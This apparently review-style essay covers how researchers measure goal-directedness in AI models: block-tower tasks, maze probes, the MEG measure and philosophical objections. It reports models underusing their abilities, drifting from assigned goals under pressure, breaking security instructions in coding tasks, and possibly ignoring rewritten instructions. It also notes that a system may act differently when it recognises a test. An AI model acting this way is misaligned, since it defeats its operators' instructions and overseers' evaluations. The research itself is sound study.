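In their environment, the model handles toy blocks by typing commands, and it can reason before each command. Every block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks.

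The skill this requires is estimating heights, so the researchers also gave each model a task in which estimating one block's height was the whole job, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that uses this skill fully:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the recorded ones.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest and note their true combined height.
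4. For comparison, note the combined height of two blocks picked at random.

"Possible" is the average of step 3 over 10,000 repetitions, and "random" is the average of step 4. With blocks of 9, 8 and 7 cm, errors of −0.2, −0.7 and +0.6 would make them look like 8.8, 7.3 and 7.6 cm. The simulated model would then pick the 9 and the 7 and build a 16 cm tower instead of a 17 cm one. If this happened in a fifth of the repetitions and the tower was 17 cm in the rest, "possible" would be 16.8 cm. "Random" is 16 cm, so a model whose real towers averaged 16.5 cm would score 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

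Averaged over all block heights, the best two-block tower is only 1.25 cm taller than a random one when there are three blocks, and 2.5 cm taller when there are five. A quarter of a centimeter therefore changes the score by at least 0.2 with three blocks and at least 0.1 with five, so small differences in score between models mean little.

The other three tasks work in a similar way.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
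|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | listing the divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | do the same and also build the towers | as above, plus building a given pair of towers |
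| Combined | do all this without knowing the heights | all of the above |

The environment made building harder by replacing a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adding a Wikipedia passage to a fifth of the status messages.

In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each. They left out runs that went on too long and models that failed to understand a task. They also tried reasoning models but could not evaluate them systematically because the models often made up the environment's replies. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking.

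### Fewer measurements

Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built without taking them. Measuring an 8 cm block and a 7 cm block once each puts them in the wrong order 17 percent of the time, while averaging four measurements of each does so 3 percent of the time.

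But a model that takes fewer measurements isn't always slacking. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest-looking of four blocks four times each and the other two only once, then built the tallest possible tower. A careful person would do the same. The score depends on the height of the tower, so skipping unneeded measurements doesn't lower it, and most of the models did build shorter towers than they could have.

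Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and even on Information Gathering and the Combined task their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The score also distinguished goal-directedness from success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building towers as instructed but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute as a whole.

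The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also asked them to build a tower of fifteen blocks, which collapsed partway through, and recorded whether they started again. The order on this task was similar except for the three Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. This is plausible, but the four tasks are not independent evidence for it, because three of them use the same tests of listing, evaluating and picking divisions. A mistake in estimating a model's skill at these would push all three scores in the same direction.

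Encouragement had a limited effect. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. On the Information Gathering task, encouragement improved performance and discouragement reduced it, mostly with five blocks. They report that the encouraged model still performed far below what its abilities allowed. This is hard to reconcile with their other finding that the model's shortfall on this task might be due to chance. They tested only one model on one task, so the result needs repeating.

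In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before a wide range of tasks, they added short messages such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a warning that effort would make no difference. Discouraging messages reliably reduced the quality and length of the answers, while encouraging ones helped only some models. One reason may be that "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction, so a model that writes a short, careless answer could be doing what the user seems to want.

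### Does a subtask measure ability?

The method assumes that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than the whole task. Suppose a model that could earn 20 points makes the same partial effort on the subtasks as on the whole task. If its subtask results predict 14 points and it earns 14, it gets a perfect score of 1.

Everitt and colleagues reply that if models didn't do their best in the subtasks, either every model would score 1 or the length of the whole task would explain the shortfall, and their results rule out both. This defends the low scores, since a model that scored below 1 must have done something better in the subtasks than in the whole task. But it doesn't show that the model did its best in the subtasks, and it gives no reason to trust a score of 1. If a model performs below its ability in the subtasks, the estimate of what it can do will be too low and its score too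 high.

In the height-estimation task, models could take as many measurements as they liked, and so get as close to the true height as they wanted. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three measurements and gave an answer 0.2 cm too low. The error might reflect limited ability or limited effort. The researchers attribute it to ability when they calculate "possible", but they also use the number of measurements in this task as an alternative measure of goal-directedness. These uses conflict because a model that measures more often in the subtask looks more goal-directed by the count, but also raises the standard for its main score, which then falls unless the model works equally hard on the tower.

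The opposite error is also possible, because combining skills may itself be a skill. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on multi-step problems, using only examples in which the model could do each step separately. A small Llama 3 model still failed the combined problem in 20 to 100 percent of these cases, depending on the task. The gap was no smaller for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the 70-billion one, and it did not always disappear in reasoning models. Lack of motivation seems an odd explanation for such failures. If the same thing happens with blocks, the estimate of possible performance is too high and the goal-directedness score is too low.

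Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before comparing towers. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first division a model thought of might not be the best. A model may also know the right approach but be unable to carry it out while keeping track of everything else.

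Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers tested this related explanation more directly by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the same work themselves, so length can't be the whole explanation, at least for Gemini models. The exceptions were mostly runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which coped worst with long conversations.

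Finally, the score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may be quite efficiently pursuing a different goal that its developer may have trained into it, such as keeping its answers short and finishing promptly. A low score shows, at most, that the model did not use its full ability on the goal the researchers gave it.

### A maze with a useless key

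Arghal and colleagues kept to one model and varied its surroundings much more. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, on square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares and six densities of walls, from none to a full maze. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, which makes 3,000 runs. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to choose one step at a time. (When the researchers hid part of the grid, even GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, kept backtracking needlessly, and they could not tell inability from a lack of goal-directedness.)

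The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent without walls to 67 percent in full mazes. This is the same confound, and the researchers may have added to it by running the model at low reasoning effort. They did so because at higher effort, it would not finish reasoning on large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal, all of which leave the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to the success rate or the share of optimal moves. They conclude that the model's behavior depends on the task and not on incidental features of particular grids.

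The test supports this less than it seems to. The mouse that always walks right, for example, succeeds half the time in corridors where the cheese is equally often at either end. Reflecting the corridors turns its successes into failures and its failures into successes, so it still succeeds half the time. A test for a consistent difference therefore finds nothing, even though the mouse acts only from habit. It would find nothing for any policy if the program that generates the grids is as likely to produce a grid as its mirror image. A better test would check whether the model's results differ more between a grid and its reflection than between two sets of runs on the same grid. The model's mostly optimal moves on so many different grids are stronger evidence against a fixed habit.

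The experiments with keys are more revealing because they add a possible rival goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Only 3 percent of all its moves were non-optimal, however, and some of those would have gone toward the key by chance. Without knowing how many, we can't say how strongly the key attracted the model.

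In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of about 100 runs. If it had no preference between the paths, a split that uneven would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments. Preferring the path with the key doesn't make the model less directed at the goal, because both paths were equally good ways to reach it. The model succeeded slightly less often with the key than without it, 71.4 against 75.5 percent, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

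Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it read about in training. The association could also come from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the experiment with an object the prompt doesn't mention, or with a key that the prompt calls useless, would help distinguish the two explanations.

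### Reading the model's map

A system can also fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings, like the mouse that doesn't know the floor will carry it backward. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors by training *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to identify what each square of the grid contained. Xu and Rivera also used activations in their test on LLaMA-2, but to recognize how a model had been trained.

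The better kind of probe got about 70 percent of the squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was less reliable about walls. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

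This is the right kind of evidence to look for, but so far it is weak. If the model were following the decoded map, its moves should be optimal on that map more often than on the real grid. But averaged over the five grid sizes, 83 percent of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 87 percent on the real grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 percent were optimal on the real grid, depending on its size. The decoded map evidently contains the probe's mistakes as well as the model's.

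The researchers got a better fit by allowing three, five or ten candidate positions for the model and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the real grid did. But every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal. A large class of candidate goals creates the same problem, and the same check is needed here, which is to test how well the extra candidates would explain random moves.

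The model's activations also contained traces of plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5 percent of the time from activations just before reasoning began, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Just after the reasoning, this rose to 66.5 percent, while the map of the grid became harder to decode. Reasoning seems to replace a general picture of the grid with a decision about what to do next.

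Being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers tested this by copying activations from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different position. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. So the network uses the information somewhere, but nobody has yet shown that it chooses moves using the particular activations the probes read.

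*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also looks for goals inside the network, and tests whether an encoding of the goal lasts while the model carries out a task. In a separate test, models of the size studied did not consistently keep pursuing a goal when something got in the way. A lasting internal encoding therefore does not guarantee the persistence that many philosophers associate with having a goal.

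### What would MEG need?

None of these experiments used MEG. MacDermott and colleagues expected little from applying it to a model's own text, where it can measure only how predictable the model is. For a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the maximum score is log 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token. A model set to always pick the most probable token scores the full 10.8, whether it is writing a proof or repeating one word. If the user allows more randomness, so that each token has an entropy of 2 nats, the score falls to 8.8, though few people would say that changing this setting changes the model's goals.

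Useful targets would be things the text brings about, such as the height of a tower, the agent's square in a grid, or the number of software tests that pass. The instruction should also be a target, just as the lamp had to be one for the mouse trained to walk to it.

The measurer would also have to treat whole commands as actions, because there are too many possible token sequences for soft value iteration. In the grids, this leaves only four actions per step. If every square had one best move, the model were equally accurate everywhere and its mistakes were spread evenly, its MEG could be at most 1.23 nats per move on the smallest grids and 0.63 on the largest, out of a possible 1.39. We couldn't tell from this drop whether the model pursued the goal less on large grids or was only worse at finding the way.

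### Goals under pressure

Other experiments test whether a model sticks to its assigned goal under pressure to pursue a different one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, and sent them a stream of news and emails favoring the other goal. They call a departure from the original goal *goal drift*.

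To measure drift, they compared each run under pressure with a baseline run without it. If a model puts 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Like capability-conditioned goal-directedness, this compares a model with itself, so being bad at picking stocks doesn't count as drift. But the researchers counted negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, which inflates the score. For example, differences of +0.1 and −0.1 give an average of 0.05 instead of 0.

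Given a plain statement of the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, with an instruction to ignore the other goal completely, reduced the drift substantially. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best of the four under the emphatic prompt.

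Later models bore this out. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit version with an emphatic prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from the older GPT-4o mini, all of them stayed at almost zero drift for thirty steps. Here the score is roughly the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, so 0 is perfect pursuit of the assigned goal and 1 is perfect pursuit of the other. (A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, since a model that picks stocks at random and one that deliberately splits the fund can both get it.)

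Menon and colleagues then varied the history the models were given instead of the pressure on them. They let GPT-4o mini run the fund for thirty steps, during which it drifted, then gave the newer models that record and had them run the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently went back to maximizing profits.

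These results come from a single record of drift, so another record might give a different order. Part of the drift also came from a misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that it should reinvest the money in stocks it already held. With a vaguer prompt, this misunderstanding would have looked like a weaker commitment to the goal.

One of their tests resembles the devaluation experiments on rats. A model pursued profits for fifteen steps. The researchers then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal, but left the record of its earlier trades in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever. The comparison isn't exact, because Adams and Dickinson confirmed that their rats had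 acquired the aversion, whereas the researchers could not tell whether these models had overlooked the new instructions or disregarded them.

The environment mattered here too. In a simulated emergency room, models were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted under ordinary pressure, which neither had done with the fund. But when the models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, all except Qwen3-235B recovered well. A ranking of the models in one environment would therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in the other.

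Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, addressed the confound of ability. They gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favored one value over another and comments in the code that argued for the opposite. They then swapped the two values and repeated the test, with ten runs each way. A model that merely loses track of its instructions should do so whichever value they favor.

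When GPT-5 mini's instructions favored speed over security, it obeyed them at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking them in all ten runs. It hardly ever broke instructions that favored security. This difference is much better evidence of a competing preference than a high rate of disobedience alone would be.

The two directions may still differ in difficulty. One instruction told the agents to write passwords directly into the code, and GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to do this even when no comments argued against it. As a second check, another language model looked for deliberate violations in these runs and found none, so the failures may have been mistakes.

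Both sets of experiments tested GPT-5 mini. It showed almost no drift over thirty steps of pressure when acting as a fund manager, but stopped following its instructions within nine tasks as a programmer.

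## Is goal-directedness a fact about the system or about the observer's description?

A realist about goals would say that GPT-5 mini is committed to some degree to its assigned goal, whatever anyone thinks about it, and that a good test detects this commitment. An instrumentalist would say that attributing a goal to the model is justified only to the extent that it helps predict what the model does.

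The researchers who devised the measures claim less than the realist does. MacDermott and colleagues treat a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Two observers with different priors can watch the same triangle cross a grid and reasonably disagree about whether it is an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

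### Real patterns

Dennett's position lies between realism and the view that goals exist only in the observer's mind. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, with some of the dots changed by random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the noise is light, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

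The same test works for a mouse. Recording which way it goes in 900 trials takes 900 bits. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, someone who knows where the cheese was needs only about 650 bits, because they can record just the departures from cheese-seeking. The saving of 0.28 bits per trial is the mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats in different units. So a goal with a positive MEG passes Dennett's test if there are enough trials for the total saving to exceed the length of the goal's description. This is a low bar, since the clockwork mouse's apparent cheese-seeking also passes, even though "turn right at walls" describes its moves far more briefly.

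Dennett also thought that two different patterns could be real in the same data. Suppose a mouse always goes right when the cheese is on the right, and goes left or right with equal probability when the cheese is on the left. Jones says that the mouse wants cheese, and Brown says that it likes the right-hand end. Each says that it makes a mistake in a quarter of trials. Both goals score 0.13 nats, and both observers would make money by betting on the mouse at even odds. But they bet on opposite moves whenever the cheese is on the left, so they disagree about which moves are mistakes.

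A third goal does better here. If the mouse values only cheese at the right-hand end, it has no reason to prefer either direction when the cheese is on the left, and the score rises to 0.35. Dennett accepts that a better interpretation may often turn up, but argues that it need not. Two interpretations may each predict correctly in some of the cases where they disagree, with no pattern that would help improve either one. He holds that no deeper fact then settles which is correct, and that the observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

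The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown make different predictions, whereas switching between temperature scales changes no predictions.

Some interpretations are still better than others, because a measurer can choose which goals to test but not whether those goals predict the mouse's behavior. Dennett attributes to Richard Rorty the view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders, and replies that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, though people have by selling them. His reply also applies to Rajcic and Søgaard, whose title uses the same image of the beholder's eye.

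### A description for every system

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices the observer has to make first: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to treat as possible causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. Even the boundary can be unclear. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how they are using it.

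They also point out that it is easy to find a goal consistent with any behavior. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behavior, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C. The zero utility function doesn't undermine MEG, because a goal that makes all actions equally good predicts behavior no better than chance. The thermostat is a harder case, because it gets the full score if it could have chosen other settings. To see that it was broken, an observer would have to find conditions in which its fixed setting gave the wrong temperature.

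The comparison with physics is limited, because a physicist who knows how two frames are moving can convert a speed in one into a speed in the other, but no such rule converts the right-walking mouse's score of 0 for cheese into its 0.69 for the right-hand end. Abel and colleagues do not formally define a frame or say which frames are defensible, leaving both to later work.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system in their framework behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial. Their observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so no further behavioral test could narrow the choice of goal and beliefs.

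Beliefs are as open to interpretation as goals. Suppose one of two levers sends cheese to a mouse's nest, where the mouse can't see it arrive. The left lever is the working one with probability 0.9, and the mouse wants at least one delivery. After pressing left, it should press right, because if the left lever works, the cheese is already there. One observer could explain these presses by saying that the mouse still thinks the left lever is probably the working one but doesn't need a second delivery. Another could explain the same presses by saying that the mouse is now certain the right lever works. McGregor and colleagues show that, for a system with no limits on its memory, an observer can always attribute beliefs of this second kind, which change as though the system knew it had not yet succeeded.

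### Cheese out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against MEG begins with examples in which acting at random is as good as any other behavior. In one, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese. They object that the definition counts any agent as directed at anything it can't influence. That would be true if the score depended only on whether the behavior was optimal, but MEG gives zero for any goal the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum score, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese.

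A zero can still be read as an absence of evidence despite their reply, because an empty grid provides none. Reporting the maximum possible score along with the actual score would avoid confusing this with the absence of a goal. A coin-tossing mouse in the ordinary corridor gets 0 out of 0.69, while any mouse in an empty corridor gets 0 out of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that capability-conditioned goal-directedness might handle such cases better. When the best possible performance equals random performance, its formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems right.

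Their next example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. If the diagram shows that nothing the stone does affects where it ends up, its score is zero. But if a careless measurer gives the stone two actions, staying put and stepping onto a piece of cheese beside it, the stone scores 0.69 as a perfect cheese-avoider because it always stays put. The zero result therefore prevents this mistake only if the diagram is right about what the system can do. The observer chooses which actions to include in the diagram, but that choice can be wrong because whether a stone can step doesn't depend on the observer.

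In the last of these examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the zero result may or may not cover this case, depending on what it means to affect a utility function, because the mouse's moves do lead to different states along the way. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for diagrams with no causal path from the decision to the utility. But even if the diagram has such a path, every policy has the same expected utility here, so the score is still zero. It can rise only if the measurer tests a different goal, such as reaching the hole as late as possible.

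### Which cheese does the mouse want?

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity and list many more possibilities. Changing the environment can help distinguish between some of them.

| Possible goals | A change that would separate them |
|---|---|
| this piece or any cheese | carry the piece away in view of the mouse and put down another |
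| this variety or any variety | offer two varieties at different distances |
| cheese or relief from hunger | let the mouse fill up on something else first |
| eating now or eating at some point | lock the cheese in a box that opens in an hour |
| eating cheese or eating cheese that it legally owns | none, if ownership makes no difference the mouse can detect |

The last row adapts their question of whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy a goal of obtaining it. Suppose a coin toss, which the mouse never sees, decides whether it owns each piece. On average, the mouse then owns half the cheese it gets, whatever its policy. Halving a utility function doesn't change its MEG, so the goals of getting cheese and getting owned cheese have the same score however the cheese moves. If the experimenter instead made the left-hand piece always the mouse's own, the two goals would predict different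 moves. But a mouse that ignored the difference might not care about ownership, or might not know about it.

The general problem is distinguishing a goal described by *n* conditions from one with an additional condition. An experimenter can often test for any particular extra condition, but can't test for them all. If cheese could vary in ten yes-or-no features, and these could matter in any combination, there would be 1,024 kinds to try. This limits how precisely behavior can specify a goal, but behavior can still rule some goals out. For example, moving the cheese shows that a cheese-seeker wasn't heading for the right-hand end.

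### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that MEG breaks down when agents influence one another. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese. Each can smell it and observe the other's decision, and both decide at the same moment. Arrows then run from each decision to the other, forming a loop, which a causal influence diagram can't contain.

Adding time to the diagram removes this loop. Each mouse can respond only to moves the other has already made, so every arrow runs from an earlier move to a later one, and the arrows can't form a loop.

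A different circularity remains when the mice compete, because each mouse's best strategy depends on the other's. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its strategy alone. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But with MEG, the second mouse's actual policy can be part of the first mouse's environment, so the measurer doesn't have to work out how two ideal mice would play. The algorithm only needs to be able to try out different policies for the first mouse in that environment.

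Competition causes a different problem for MEG. Suppose a corridor has three pieces of cheese at its left end and one at its right. A big mouse guards one end at a time and tries to leave a small mouse as little as possible. At equilibrium, the small mouse goes left a quarter of the time and the big mouse guards the left three-quarters of the time. If the big mouse's policy stays fixed, going left gets the small mouse ¼ × 3 = 0.75 pieces on average, and going right gets it ¾ × 1 = 0.75. All the small mouse's policies are equally good, so its MEG is 0. If the measurer instead lets the big mouse relearn after every change in the small mouse's policy, going left a quarter of the time is the single best policy, and the same definition gives 0.13 nats.

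The measurer must therefore choose what to hold fixed. If both ends had one piece, the small mouse's best policy would be to toss a coin. The mouse would then score zero on either method, because MEG does not count deliberate unpredictability as goal-directedness.

The answer may well be too hard to compute for larger games, but it is still a matter of fact, like whether White can force a win in chess.

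### Separating a goal from the way a system pursues it

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more serious reason to doubt that behavior alone can reveal a goal. Their observer knows neither the reward function nor the planner that turns it into actions. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line long, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. The table lists four explanations of the same mouse's cheese-seeking behavior.

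| What the mouse wants | How it turns this into action |
|---|---|
| to get the cheese | does what best achieves its goal |
| to avoid the cheese | does what worst achieves its goal |
| nothing | goes toward the cheese regardless |
| to take each step toward the cheese for its own sake | takes the most rewarding step available now |

All four explanations predict the same move wherever the cheese is, so moving the cheese can't distinguish between them. Amin and Singh designed experiments that could identify a reward function, but only because they assumed an optimal agent. An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function, even with complete knowledge of the policy.

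This matters most to someone who wants to help. Suppose a helper must give an animal cheese or withhold it, and the right decision is worth 1 to the animal and the wrong one −1, so a wrong decision loses 2 compared with the right one. If the animal's behavior can't show whether it likes cheese, the helper's safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average whether or not the animal likes cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

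Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably isn't the simplest, because the trivial explanations add only a line or two to a description of the policy, while a sensible one has to include extra information about the person's biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what these people wanted from their mistakes would have to include the size of the effect for each good.

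The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and it may be wrong. The shortest program for a person's policy might run their real planner on their real goals, in which case the trivial explanations would contain the sensible one and could not be simpler than it. Even then, the reversed explanation would need only two extra minus signs. If these take five bits, a preference for simplicity favors the sensible explanation by 32 to 1, and observing more behavior would not raise those odds.

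Another reason to prefer the sensible explanation is that it would be strange for evolution to produce mice that wanted to avoid food and reliably failed. But this reason relies on knowing where mice come from, not on observing their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. They conclude that people, who often agree about what others want, must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

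The result does little to weaken Dennett's strategy as a way of predicting behavior. The forum post *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes the intentional stance, which an observer takes to predict a system better, from a stance taken to find out the system's preferences and satisfy them. The four explanations of the mouse predict its behavior equally well, so someone trying to help the mouse can't use successful predictions to choose which explanation to act on.

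### Where each measure supplies the missing assumption

A measure can give a definite answer only because it assumes in advance how goals lead to actions and which goals are possible.

| Measure | How a goal leads to actions | Where the candidate goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | soft-optimal policy with one value of β | the target variables |
| Orseau and colleagues | best action, apart from errors at an unknown rate | a short list, or all goals weighted by simplicity |
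| Xu and Rivera | near-optimal policy | random reward functions |
| Kenton and colleagues | optimal policy after every change that the system learns about | the variables in the diagram |
| capability-conditioned goal-directedness | full use of the abilities shown in subtasks | the prompt |

MEG assumes that the mouse is soft-optimal. This rules out the explanation that the mouse goes to the cheese without wanting anything, because a soft-optimal mouse with no preferences would choose at random. The assumption doesn't rule out the explanation that the mouse wants to avoid the cheese but acts against its preferences, unless the measurer also requires β to be positive.

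These assumptions are reasonable but unproven. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that attributing a goal is mere interpretation by pointing out that a measure at least makes the interpretation explicit. It adds that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behavior well, not that a particular objective is the agent's own. This is fair, although a high score for a specific goal also shows that this goal predicts the behavior.

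### Looking inside

Internal evidence could separate explanations that predict the same behavior from an unaltered system. If one part of the system stores a goal and another part plans, an experimenter could change the stored goal and see whether the same planning now serves the new one. MacDermott and colleagues add that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables its goal concerns, and that this description might still hold when the environment changes. In 2024 they judged this research too young to replace behavioral measures, but hoped to combine the two by letting the candidate goals depend on a network's hidden states. Another reason to look inside is that a system able to recognize a test may behave differently during it.

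But a system may have no separate part that stores its goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett replied that behavior can be orderly without an orderly process behind it. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He illustrated this by producing nearly the same black and white bars in two ways. One program printed clean bars and added noise. The other had no instruction to draw a bar with sharp edges. It started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly picked a narrow strip at random, turning all its dots to whichever color was in the majority.

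Goals raise the same difficulty, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Two systems may both seek cheese by different means, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. They cite a study of neural activity in mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that the animals represented their progress through a task.

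The surroundings may also help to determine what a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Examining its brain would reveal the goal "yellow", and we would have to look at its environment to see that the yellow thing is cheese. An experimenter could test the mouse's behavior by putting a yellow block of soap in the grid. A mouse that seeks yellow will approach the soap as readily as the cheese, at least until it tastes the soap.

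Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks easy enough that training was sure to succeed. They then trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but grant that the result might be due to the type of classifier.

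The experiment shows less than this. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks led to different behavior, the difference must have been somewhere in the weights. In a purely linear network, multiplying the layers together would reveal it. If the networks had hidden layers, reordering the units in a layer would have rearranged the weights without changing the behavior. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a classifier given at most 1,000 networks can't easily learn to ignore the order. Researchers who study goals inside networks usually read activations instead of raw weights, as Arghal and colleagues did with their probes. Sorting points into two groups is also a goal only in a weak sense, since nothing these networks did affected their surroundings.

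Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place many agents in a realistic simulation and look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without attributing goals to anyone. This could reveal behavior that would never appear in a corridor. But to say that an agent persisted, an observer must say what it persisted at, which again requires choosing candidate goals. Someone must also choose the simulated environments. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions openly and use the measures only in suitable settings. This position is much closer to MacDermott and colleagues' own reading of MEG than the dispute over objectivity suggests.
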